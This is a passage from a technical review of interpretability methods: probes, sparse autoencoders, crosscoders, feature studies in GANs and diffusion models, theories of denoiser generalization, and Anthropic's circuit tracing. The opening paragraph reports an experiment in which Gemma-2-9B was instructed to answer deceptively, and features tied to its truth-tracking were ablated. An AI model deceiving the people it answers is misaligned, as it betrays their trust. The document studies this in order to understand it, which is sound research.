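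Even when a probe's direction affects behaviour, the parts that the probe weights most may not be responsible. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder (explained below) to break a truth probe into smaller features, then ranked the features twice, by alignment with the probe and by how strongly the model's answer responded to a small change in each. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Ablating 16 features that were high in both rankings flipped 13% of answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27%. Ablating an equal number of features that were high only in the probe ranking flipped 6%, and ablating random ones flipped 1%.

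When the team ranked features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap shrank to 12% versus 9%. The comparison also favours the shared features because the team chose them partly for their influence on the answer. Ablating the shared features didn't make the model honest. In one test, 86 of the 90 answers that flipped went from "true" to "false", regardless of the facts.

Steering adds a vector instead of removing one:

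$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

Steering adds a vector $v$, scaled by $\alpha$, to a model's activations. The vector can be a probe's direction, or the difference between average activations with and without the property. If $\alpha$ is too small, the output doesn't change, and if it is too large, the text becomes incoherent, so researchers have to check that the output still makes sense and compare the effect with that of a random vector of equal length. Successful steering shows that a direction can influence the output, but not that the model normally relies on it, because the added vector may push activations to values that never occur naturally.

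### Sparse autoencoders

Probes find only properties that someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions from activations without any labels. It encodes an activation $x$ as a list of strengths $z$, most of them zero, and rebuilds $x$ from them:

$$z=f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $f$ sets negative values to zero. Each column $d_j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one dictionary entry. People often call the entries "features", but whether an entry matches anything the network uses is a separate question. The standard training loss is

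$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\|z\|_1\big]$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises the sum of the strengths, which keeps most of them at zero. The two terms conflict because shrinking the strengths makes the reconstruction less accurate. For a single feature of strength $a$ along a direction of length 1, the loss is lowest at $z=a-\lambda/2$, or at zero if that is negative. With $\lambda=0.4$, the autoencoder records a strength of 1 as 0.8 and a strength of 0.15 as 0. A smaller $\lambda$ improves the reconstruction, but more entries are active at once and each is harder to interpret. TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest strengths, but choosing $k$ involves the same tradeoff.

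For example, the dictionaries for the small language model Gemma-2-2B in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) had 73,728 entries for activations of 2,304 dimensions. Between 80 and 320 entries were active at a time.

A dictionary this large has to be labeled automatically. For each entry, Korznikov and colleagues collected up to 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly and had GPT-4o-mini write a short description. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini then saw only the description and predicted which of 100 new passages activated the entry. Half of the passages did, so guessing would score 0.5. This tests whether the description matches what activates the entry, but not whether it matches what the entry makes the network more likely to output.

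Some entries never activate at all. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, used the same settings on two networks and found almost no dead entries for the language model GPT-2 but 72% for AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. The cause is a large constant offset in the activations. Let $\gamma$ be the size of the average activation divided by the size of the variation around it. For a TopK autoencoder with 64 of 8,192 entries active, their formula puts the share of dead entries before training at

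$$\Phi\Big(2.42-\frac{4.26}{\gamma}\Big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At $\gamma=15$, about the value for AlphaFold3, this gives 98%. Subtracting the average activation first brought the actual share from 98% to under 5%. Vision models also tended to have more dead entries than language models, so a property missing from an image model's dictionary may still be present in the model.

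### Crosscoders

Two separately trained dictionaries are hard to compare, because their entries don't correspond. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models, A and B. It takes the activations of both on the same input, encodes them together and rebuilds each from the same strengths:

$$z=f(W^A_{\text{enc}}x^A+W^B_{\text{enc}}x^B+b),\qquad \hat x^A=W^A_{\text{dec}}\,z+b^A,\qquad \hat x^B=W^B_{\text{dec}}\,z+b^B$$

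Each entry then has two directions, $d_j^A$ and $d_j^B$. If their lengths are similar, both models represent the property. If the length of $d_j^B$ is near zero, only A seems to represent it. This makes crosscoders useful for comparing a model before and after training.

The usual penalty, $\lambda\sum_j z_j\big(\|d_j^A\|+\|d_j^B\|\big)$, can exaggerate the difference. As in the single-model example, a property with strength 1 in A and 0.15 in B would appear to be missing from B at $\lambda=0.4$. One can check for this by testing directly whether the entry helps explain B's activations. Korznikov and colleagues suggest applying their checks to crosscoders as well, but haven't done so.

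### How far to trust a dictionary

Korznikov and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time, and gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the true directions. The other three recovered only 7–9%, and nearly all of those were the most common ones. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't prove that an SAE has found the right features.

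They argue that real networks would be harder still, because their features are also correlated. But this space has only 100 dimensions. Random directions in it typically have cosines of about 0.1, so 20 active features disturb a simple dot-product reading by about 0.45. By my estimate, about 40 inactive features would look as strong as a typical active one. The same estimate gives almost none for *SynthSAEBench*, which has 768 dimensions and 34 active features.

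Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark has 16,384 features, with correlations and hierarchies among them, but the SAEs they tested had only 4,096 entries. They treated each entry as a detector for the feature it matched best and computed an F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are right with the share of occurrences detected. The best type of SAE reached about 0.88, while probes trained with labels averaged 0.974. Whatever its score, an SAE of this size can cover at most a quarter of the features. All the features were directions by design, so they attribute the shortfall to the autoencoders rather than to the idea of features as directions, and conclude that better autoencoders are worth building.

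On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with versions in which they fixed one part at random values. The table shows results for one type of SAE on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. The probing column gives the accuracy of classifying text by properties such as topic and sentiment from a single entry. In the editing test, they replaced some of the strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" to see whether the model would place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the country and at keeping the language.

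| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept close to its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the random versions match trained SAEs. The random decoder's editing score of 0.55 is close to failure, because an edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5 just by preserving everything it should preserve. The version that comes closest to full training also isn't very random. Its directions must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting values, but they can still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a true feature, compared with about 0.02 by chance. The probing and labelling scores are more worrying. The nearly random decoder had an average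 label score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 after full training. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

Heap and colleagues (2025) found that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) produce interpretable features even for transformers with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the words in the text, and an SAE can pick up patterns in those words. An interpretable feature may therefore reflect the data rather than anything the network learned.

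The sparsity penalty causes two further problems. In feature splitting, several narrow entries divide up one broader concept. In feature absorption, a general entry fails to activate where a more specific one is active. Suppose a network represents "animal" and "dog" as perpendicular directions, and both have strength 1 whenever the text mentions a dog. Two separate entries would give a sparsity penalty of 2. A single entry halfway between them reconstructs the activation equally well with a strength of $\sqrt2$, which gives a penalty of about 1.41. Training therefore favours an "animal" entry that responds to every animal except dogs, and anyone who tested it on dogs would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't represent them as animals.

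Large dictionaries also contain many entries that match a given property by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, looked for entries related to sentiment in a dictionary for Pythia-70M, a very small language model. He took the 512 most active entries and made a decoy for each, with the same correlations but no connection of its own to the labels. He then fitted one classifier to entries and decoys together, and computed

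$$W_j=|\beta_j|-|\tilde\beta_j|$$

where $\beta_j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ are the weights of entry $j$ and its decoy. For irrelevant entries, $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of large negative values indicates how many of the large positive ones are false. With a target of at most 10% false discoveries, he selected 129 entries.

Enkhbayar describes the other 75% as noise or spurious correlations, but that doesn't follow, because an entry for dates could be genuine and still be unrelated to sentiment. He also ran the test with a single random seed and assumed, when building the decoys, that the strengths followed a Gaussian distribution, which is doubtful for values that are mostly zero.

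Other results are hard to attribute to chance. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) looked for dictionary entries that respond to a whole category of images, such as all the kinds of whale in a dataset. In dictionaries for DINOv2, a network that analyses images, 479 of 491,520 entries covered over 99% of a category, compared with 6 of 491,520 random vectors. The count can include entries for a single kind of object, but one layer alone had 90 entries that covered broader groups completely. However, random vectors are an easier baseline to beat than the partly trained SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues, and the 479 entries are only 0.1% of the total.

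The disagreement over steering is partly about which entries to use. SAEs steered poorly on the AxBench benchmark. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* replies that researchers usually choose entries by what activates them and should instead choose them by their effect on the output. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise finds that the entries most correlated with a behaviour aren't the best for steering, and suggests also using the related entries that splitting produces.

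### Tests for a claimed feature

A claimed feature should predict its property on new data, and do so better than a control based on the most likely shortcut. Its label should also correctly predict when the entry is inactive, including in special cases where absorption can stop it from activating. If researchers searched thousands of entries to find the feature, they need to correct for the search or confirm the result on new data.

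When a feature is a dictionary entry, Korznikov and colleagues recommend training their partly random versions of the dictionary on the same data, with several seeds, and comparing them with the ordinary dictionary on each measure separately. A claim that the network learned the feature in training also needs a comparison with a randomly initialised network.

A claim about what a generative component produces needs interventions as well:

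- Removing the feature should change the output more than removing the same number of random directions or entries, while the output stays coherent.
- Adding it should increase the intended property and leave unrelated ones alone, as in the test with Paris.
- Both effects should hold on inputs that the researchers didn't use to choose the feature.

If removal has no effect, researchers should check whether they can still read the property from what remains before concluding that the model doesn't use it.

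## Features inside image generators

With an image generator, anyone can see what an intervention does. If some part of a layer represents trees, switching it off should remove the trees from the picture and leave the buildings unchanged. Researchers first tried this on GANs and later on diffusion models, where a feature can also affect the image at some denoising steps and not at others.

### Objects in a GAN

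In *GAN Dissection* (2018), Bau, Zhu and colleagues studied generators that each produce one type of scene, such as churches, kitchens or conference rooms. Each layer of such a generator computes several hundred grids of numbers, called units, and each position in a grid corresponds to a region of the picture. The later layers draw the picture from these grids alone, so every layer must contain all the information about the objects. The team wanted to know whether particular units hold the information about particular objects.

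To match units with objects, they enlarged each unit's grid to the size of the picture and marked the area where it exceeded a threshold. A separate network marked the area that each object covers. The score for unit $u$ and object class $c$ was

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c}=\frac{\text{area marked for both}}{\text{area marked for at least one}}$$

One unit in a dining-room generator scored 0.34 for tables of many colours and shapes, seen from many viewpoints. If the two areas are equally large, a score of 0.34 means that about half of each overlaps the other. The team counted a unit as a match if it scored above 0.05 (about a tenth overlap for equal areas) with a pixel accuracy above 75%, so the totals can include weak matches.

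In one study, people described the units in one layer of a model that generates images of living rooms. For 201 of the 512 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. An automatic labeling method gave 154 of these 201 units a confident label, which matched the word people used in 104 cases.

What a unit matches depends on its layer. In a generator with 14 convolutional layers, almost no units in the first layer matched objects, but many in layers 4 to 7 did. Units from layer 10 onwards matched materials, edges and colours.

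Overlap doesn't prove that a unit causes an object to appear, so Bau and colleagues searched for the 20 units with the largest effect on each kind of object and set them to zero. In conference rooms, this removed most of the people, curtains and windows. Tables and chairs became smaller or sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were as hard to remove from bedrooms as tables and chairs were from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suspect that the generator has learned to produce these objects as essential parts of their scenes. The information about chairs may also be spread over more than 20 units.

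Some units produced visible flaws instead of objects. Researchers picked out 20 of them by eye and switched them off. On images that strongly activated these units, this lowered the FID from 43.2 to 27.1, while switching off 20 random units left it unchanged. People preferred the repaired image to the original 72% of the time.

Forcing 20 "door" units to a high value at one position had effects that depended on the rest of the picture. On a building, it produced a door whose size, material and orientation suited the wall. In the sky or on a tree, it produced nothing, so later layers must have suppressed the signal.

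### Layout in the early denoising steps

A diffusion model applies the same denoiser many times, so researchers can ask at which step a feature appears. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, looked for scene layout in Stable Diffusion v1, whose training data included no depth measurements. The model denoises a compressed version of the picture, and a VAE decoder turns the result into pixels.

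The researchers generated images in 15 steps and labeled them with two existing vision models. One marked the main object, and the other estimated the distance to each part of the scene. After removing unsuitable images, they used 246 to train linear probes and 371 to test them. The probes took their input from the denoiser's self-attention layers, which combine information from across the image.

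The Dice score measures how well the predicted object area matches the labelled one, where 1 is a perfect match. For depth, the table gives the error, so lower is better.

| Probe reads from | Object, step 5 | Object, step 15 | Depth error, step 5 | Depth error, step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| VAE | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Untrained denoiser, best result | – | 0.30 | – | 0.95 |

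The probes could outline the main object at step 2. By step 5 they could predict the layout almost as well as at the final step, although the picture still looked like noise. The vision model for depth failed on the unfinished pictures until about step 11. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the probes were trained on activations from noisy steps, while the vision models were trained on ordinary photographs.

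This kind of sampler adds no new noise along the way. The initial noise and the prompt together determine the final picture, so the layout information must be present from the start. The probes also show that the denoiser makes the layout available in a simple, linear form within a few steps.

To test whether the denoiser uses this information, Chen and colleagues shifted the outline of the main object by 90 to 120 pixels in each direction, in pictures 512 pixels wide. They then adjusted the activations until the probe predicted the shifted outline, and let the denoiser finish with the same prompt and initial noise. The median Dice score between the new object and the shifted outline was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the original picture. Shifting the depth map also worked, reducing the median error from 1.02 to 0.63.

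A random disturbance is unlikely to move an object to a chosen place, so these activations influence the layout. The team changed them during the first five steps for objects and the first three for depth, because later changes could no longer move the object.

### Dictionaries for diffusion models

Probes found depth and objects only because the researchers looked for them. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on FLUX.1 Schnell, a 12-billion-parameter text-to-image transformer that can produce an image in a single step. Most of their work used a layer about halfway through the model.

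At first, over 99% of the autoencoder's dictionary entries never activated. Most of the variation in the activations lay along a few dozen directions, and the autoencoder could explain over 60% of the variance with those alone. Rescaling the activations so that every direction varied equally brought the share of dead entries below 30%.

The team labelled the entries and scored the labels much as Korznikov and colleagues did for text, but used images and the model Gemini 2.0 Flash. The autoencoder's entries scored higher overall than the network's own neurons, although a few neurons scored extremely well. A second type of dictionary, made of actual activations instead of learned directions, scored about the same as the autoencoder. On inspection, its entries mostly stood for colours, textures and regions, whereas the autoencoder had more entries for things like hats and faces. The label scores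 did not reflect this difference, which matters for editing pictures.

Steering by adding an entry's direction to part of the image often produced what its label described, but only if the prompt was already related to it. Adding the direction for anime style changed the result for "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Steering at every step left visible flaws, so the team steered only the first five of seven steps. Subtracting a direction could remove small details at most.

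These are selected examples without a measured success rate. The autoencoders were trained only on the first step, which starts from pure noise, so steering at later steps used their directions at noise levels not covered in training. This could explain some of the failures.

A dictionary for a single step can't show when a feature enters the picture, and one for all steps has a different problem. Much of what a denoiser computes at one step is still there at the next. Suppose a feature enters at the second of five steps with strength 1, and 80% of it carries over each time. Its strengths are then 0, 1, 0.8, 0.64 and 0.51, and an autoencoder that has to rebuild all of them learns an entry spread over four steps. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, first subtract what a linear model predicts from the step before:

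$$r_i=a_i-(W_i\,a_{i-1}+b_i)$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation at step $i$, and $W_i$ and $b_i$ come from a regression over many images. In the example, the remainders are 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the feature appears only at the step where it enters. The autoencoder trains on the first activation and all the remainders, and each entry can be translated back into a direction for every step.

They tested this on one middle layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 50,000 generated images and six of the 50 denoising steps. They also checked whether the entries reveal timing by switching the prompt partway through, for example from a cat to a tiger, and trying to recover at which of four moments the switch happened.

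| | Trained on remainders | Trained on raw activations |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, raw activations | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Variance explained, remainders | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Entries that act mainly at one transition | 64% | 4% |
| The same, measured without the linear model | 59% | 37% |
| Switch found by a trained classifier (chance 0.25) | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Switch read off the five most changed entries | 0.60 | 0.25 |

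The gap between 64% and 4% overstates the new method's advantage, because that measure relies on the same linear model used in the method's training. The prompt-switch results are better evidence. An earlier switch changes the picture more, so a classifier could succeed just by measuring the size of the change. When the team removed this clue, the ordinary autoencoder's score fell to 0.27 and the new one's rose to 0.54. A classifier that saw the activations themselves reached 0.60.

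A classifier did even better, at 0.63, with a separate autoencoder for each step, but the autoencoders' entries can't be followed from one step to the next. For steering, the new method had the largest effect for a given amount of distortion, though most differences between methods were within the margin of error.

Of the entries trained on remainders, 21% acted mainly in the last two of the five transitions. One of these responded to necklaces on display busts and was strongest at the final step, after the stage at which Chen and colleagues could still move objects. Yeung and colleagues also applied the method to a diffusion transformer, with similar success. However, they studied only one layer of each model. Their method is also currently better for identifying when something changed than what changed, since the five most changed entries don't reveal the kind of edit.

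### Concepts that generators leave out

A complementary approach is to look for features that are missing from generated images. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) took 10,000 captioned images from LAION-5B, a large web dataset, and used four generators (Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky) to produce new images from the same captions.

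The team passed the real and generated images through DINOv2, the image-analysis network from the previous section, and then through an autoencoder with 32,000 entries. For each entry $k$, they compared the average strength $\xi_k$ in the two sets:

$$\delta(k)=\sigma\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}[\xi_k]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[\xi_k]\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

A value of 0.5 means no difference. They call a concept suppressed below 0.1 and exaggerated above 0.9.

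All four generators suppressed concepts more often than they exaggerated them. They suppressed bird feeders, DVD discs and the white areas of documents, among other concepts, and exaggerated wooden backgrounds, palm trees and the shadows under animals. Some gaps were specific to one model. For example, Kandinsky left out pans that the other three drew correctly. The two versions of Stable Diffusion had similar profiles, with a correlation of 0.82, while version 1.5's profile had a correlation of only 0.41 with PixArt's and 0.46 with Kandinsky's.

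The score depends on average strength, not frequency alone, and crosses either threshold only if the averages for real and generated images differ by about 2.2. A concept could therefore vanish completely from generated images without counting as suppressed. For example, if an entry had strength 20 in 1% of real images and never appeared in generated ones, the difference would be 0.2 and the score 0.45.

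Bohacek and colleagues found that rare concepts tended to have larger discrepancies than common ones. This is consistent with the loss of rare items under finite sampling, but a concept found in one image out of 2,000 appears only about five times in their sample, so chance may account for part of the pattern. Captions may also contribute, because a generator given only a caption can't be expected to include a bird feeder the caption doesn't mention.

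The paper also compares Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a version fine-tuned on human preferences. The fine-tuned model's images were closer on average to the real images with the same captions, which the paper interprets as a better match with the training distribution. A loss of variety could also reduce this distance. If real images with a given caption vary around an average with variance $v$, a perfect generator's images have an expected squared distance of $2v$ from them, while a generator that always produces the average image has an expected squared distance of only $v$.

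These measurements all use DINOv2's representations of finished images, so they don't show whether the denoiser lacks a feature for bird feeders or has one and seldom uses it. The VAE in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' training loop still had a feature for glasses after it stopped generating them, since it could reconstruct them from real photographs.

### Why a perfect denoiser can only copy

Much of image generation may not depend on features for objects. The argument for this starts from the earlier point that a perfectly trained denoiser could only reproduce its training images.

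Training shows the denoiser a noisy image $y=x+sz$, where $x$ is a training image, $z$ is standard Gaussian noise and $s$ is the noise level, and asks for $x$. The answer with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all the training images, weighted by how likely each is to have produced $y$:

$$f^\star(y)=\sum_i w_i\,x_i,\qquad w_i\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{\|y-x_i\|^2}{2s^2}\Big)$$

Suppose the training set consists of two numbers, $-1$ and $+1$. Then

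$$f^\star(y)=\frac{e^{y/s^2}-e^{-y/s^2}}{e^{y/s^2}+e^{-y/s^2}}=\tanh\Big(\frac{y}{s^2}\Big)$$

If the only training points are $+1$ and $-1$, the best estimate of the clean value behind a noisy value of 0.5 is 0.46 at noise level 1 and 0.96 at noise level 0.5. As the noise falls towards zero, the estimate approaches $+1$ for every positive noisy value and $-1$ for every negative one. Sampling runs from high noise to low noise, so it ends at one of the two training points. It can never produce 0.3, even if values like 0.3 are common in the real distribution.

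An image denoiser that fit its training objective perfectly would reproduce its training images. Once a sample is slightly closer to one training image than to the others, that image gets more weight and pulls the sample closer still. Real denoisers fall short of this optimum. Noise in training alone would be unlikely to produce sensible new pictures, so researchers look for the explanation in the network's biases, meaning the kinds of function it learns most easily.

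### Harmonic patterns

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of denoisers on sets of face photographs with no image in common, then started both denoisers in each pair from the same noise. With up to 100 training images, each network copied from its own set, but with 100,000, the two produced nearly the same face, which resembled nothing in either set.

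At that size, the result hardly depends on which photographs the network was trained on. This is strong evidence against copying, but it doesn't prove that the networks learned the true distribution of faces, because two networks with the same bias would make the same mistakes.

To identify the bias, the team analysed how the output changes with small changes in the input. Around any given noisy image, their denoisers act approximately as

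$$f(y)=\sum_k\lambda_k\,\langle y,e_k\rangle\,e_k$$

The network breaks the image down into patterns $e_k$, keeps a fraction $\lambda_k$ of each and adds them up again. If a denoiser knew the clean image and had a fixed set of patterns, the best fraction would be

$$\lambda_k=\frac{c_k^2}{c_k^2+s^2}$$

where $c_k$ is the strength of pattern $k$ in the clean image. A pattern three times as strong as the noise keeps 90% of its strength, and one a third as strong keeps 10%. Denoising therefore works well when a few patterns capture most of the image.

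In the trained networks, the patterns were waves that followed the outlines in the image and filled its smooth areas. The patterns varied with the image, and the networks kept less of the finer waves. Mathematicians already knew that patterns of this kind are close to optimal for artificial images made of smooth regions with smooth boundaries. Networks trained on such images improved at almost exactly the best possible rate as the noise fell.

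The more telling tests used images for which waves are a poor choice. In one, each image showed a disc that could vary in only five ways: horizontal position, vertical position, size, brightness and background brightness. An optimal denoiser at low noise needs just five patterns for these images. The network found all five but also kept some unnecessary waves along the disc's edge and in the background, so it let too much noise through. In another test, Kadkhodaie and colleagues scrambled the pixels of every face in the same way. This removes no information, yet the networks did much worse. The preference for waves must therefore come from the network and its training, and it helps because it suits photographs.

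### Patch mosaics

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, give an account that predicts individual images. It applies to convolutional networks, which compute each output pixel from a limited neighbourhood and use the same rule everywhere. Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best possible denoiser under these two restrictions. Apart from a rescaling, it has the same form as the perfect denoiser above, but it compares patches instead of whole images:

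$$f(y)_{\text{pixel}}=\sum_p w_p\,p_{\text{centre}},\qquad w_p\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{\|y_{\text{patch}}-p\|^2}{2s^2}\Big)$$

The sum runs over every patch $p$ from every position in every training image. Each pixel's value moves towards the centre pixel values of the patches most like its surroundings. Distant pixels can follow different training images, so the result is a mosaic of training patches that fit together locally.

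If the training set contains one black image and one white image, a perfect denoiser can produce only those two images. A local denoiser that uses patches of 3 by 3 pixels can produce any black-and-white picture in which every pixel has the majority colour of the patch centred on it. Stripes two pixels wide meet this condition, because six of the nine pixels in each patch share the colour of the centre. The number of such pictures grows exponentially with image size.

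Kamb and Ganguli's theory has no trained weights. They only had to choose the patch size for each noise level, which they measured in trained networks. The patches were large early in generation and less than about five pixels wide near the end. This matches the order in which image generators form an image, with layout first and detail later, although the theory contains no feature for layout.

They then gave the theory and the trained networks the same initial noise. The images were small, and those of faces were at most 32 pixels wide. According to the abstract, the theory accounts for a median of 94% to 96% of the variation in pixel values for the best network on each of four datasets. The detailed results are slightly lower for two of the datasets, at most 90% for CIFAR-10 and 93% for pictures of clothing.

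The theory also reproduced particular mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. At the late stage, each pixel depends only on a few pixels around it, so a leg can form in one part of the picture regardless of how many there already are.

The theory works less well for networks with self-attention layers, which allow any part of the image to influence a pixel. For one such network, trained on CIFAR-10, the theory's median match to the output was 77%. A perfect denoiser, which only copies training images, reached 48% on the same images, so a theory can match many pixel values by getting the broad areas of colour right. In many cases the network produced a recognisable object where the theory predicted only a jumble of patches that fit their neighbours.

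Chen and colleagues also found that attention layers held the clearest information about depth and objects. In Stable Diffusion, the convolutional layers did worse, and improved only where the network had shrunk the image to an 8 by 8 grid, so that a small neighbourhood covered much of the picture. The local theory and the evidence for object features may therefore describe different parts of the same denoiser. Local rules could produce plausible texture and edges, and attention could combine the parts into one object. Kamb and Ganguli leave the role of attention to future work, and no experiment described here removes the object features from a large model to see whether a patch mosaic remains.

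### Borrowing features from recognition networks

Generators and recognition networks both need to represent objects, but they are trained for different tasks. A recognition network can ignore the exact texture of a dog's fur, while a denoiser that ignores it loses accuracy. Researchers can test whether recognition features would help denoisers by supplying those features during training.

Representation alignment (REPA), a method from 2024, does this with an additional term in the training loss:

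$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{denoise}}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(g(h),\,v\big)\big]$$

Here $h$ is the denoiser's activation for a patch of the noisy image, $v$ is the activation of a recognition network such as DINOv2 for the same patch of the clean image, and $g$ is a small network that translates between them. With this term, a large diffusion transformer took under 400,000 training steps to reach the quality that took 7 million steps without it, a speed-up of about 17.5 times.

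The usual interpretation is that denoisers need features like these and learn them slowly on their own. This is plausible, because the denoising loss weights every pixel equally and a denoiser can improve most pixels without recognizing the object. But the speed-up doesn't include the compute used to train DINOv2, which was trained on far more images. REPA is partly distillation, as described in the first section, so some of the gain may come from DINOv2's training data.

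*What matters for Representation Alignment* (2025) compared many recognition networks as teachers and found that their accuracy at classifying images poorly predicted how much they helped the denoiser. How well their activations preserved the spatial relations between patches mattered more. This fits the weakness of the local theory, which gets the patches right but their arrangement wrong. *REPA Works Until It Doesn't* (2025) found that alignment speeds up early training but can hinder the denoiser later, and recommends switching it off partway through. A denoiser seems to need recognition features early in training and, later, details that recognition networks have learned to discard.

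## Features inside language models

The training of a language model scores it only on the next token, so one might expect its features to describe the next token and little else. But the loss adds up over all positions in a text, and attention lets later positions read the activations of earlier ones. If $L_{t'}$ is the loss on the token that the model predicts at position $t'$, the training signal for the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ is

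$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}=\sum_{t'\ge t}\frac{\partial L_{t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

Only the term with $t'=t$ concerns the next token. The other terms reward the activation for containing information that helps predict later tokens. Even the next token can depend on something the text never mentions. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model that hasn't memorised the sentence has to infer that the animal is a spider.

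This explains why a model might have such features. Interventions can test whether it uses them.

### Circuit tracing

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a method from Anthropic for following features from the prompt to the output. A transformer layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. A single neuron in an MLP often responds to many unrelated things, so the team trained a more readable substitute, the cross-layer transcoder:

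$$a^\ell=\text{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}\,x^\ell),\qquad \hat y^\ell=\sum_{\ell'\le\ell}W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ lists the strengths of that layer's features, and JumpReLU sets any strength below a threshold to zero. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations it reads, while a transcoder uses them to predict the MLP's output. $\hat y^\ell$ is that prediction. Each feature reads from one layer but can write to that layer and every later one.

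Replacing a model's MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For a small 18-layer transformer, the best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original 50% of the time. The test excluded tokens that the original predicted incorrectly or with over 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is presumably higher.

The replacement model is still too inaccurate for studying a particular answer. Researchers therefore build a local version for each prompt, which uses the original model's attention patterns and adds error terms to correct the transcoder's errors. Its output then matches the original's exactly, but the two models may still use different mechanisms.

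An attribution graph shows how features in this local model affect one another. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the value

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of the first feature and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight connecting them. The edges into a feature add up to its strength before the threshold. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains, after which researchers group related features by hand. The graph shows what information attention moved but not why the model attended to that position.

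In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. They report that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from these successes, so they show that a mechanism exists but not how common it is.

The team then checks each graph by changing features in the original model. Some agreement with the graph is guaranteed, because the procedure fixes the earlier layers at values that match it, so the effect on the model's output is better evidence. Neuronpedia describes replications and extensions that Anthropic has worked on with researchers from several organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind.

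### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the second line began. The next token was "His", so the model represented possible rhyming words several tokens before it wrote one.

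To test this, they suppressed both features and added one for "green" at one position at a time. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the words before the ending to suit "habit", so the feature influenced the whole line and not just the rhyme.

In a random sample of 25 poems, adding the feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word 70% of the time. Some lines no longer rhymed, such as one about a bot named Claude "who tried to be helpful and green". The suppression test is still better evidence that the model normally relies on these features.

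The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it examined. The transcoder may have missed some of these features, or the model may not always plan.

### Adding 36 and 59

For the sum 36 + 59, the graph contained two parallel paths. One used features for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, and estimated the sum as near 92. The other used a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that promotes answers ending in 5. If "near 92" means 88 to 97, 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

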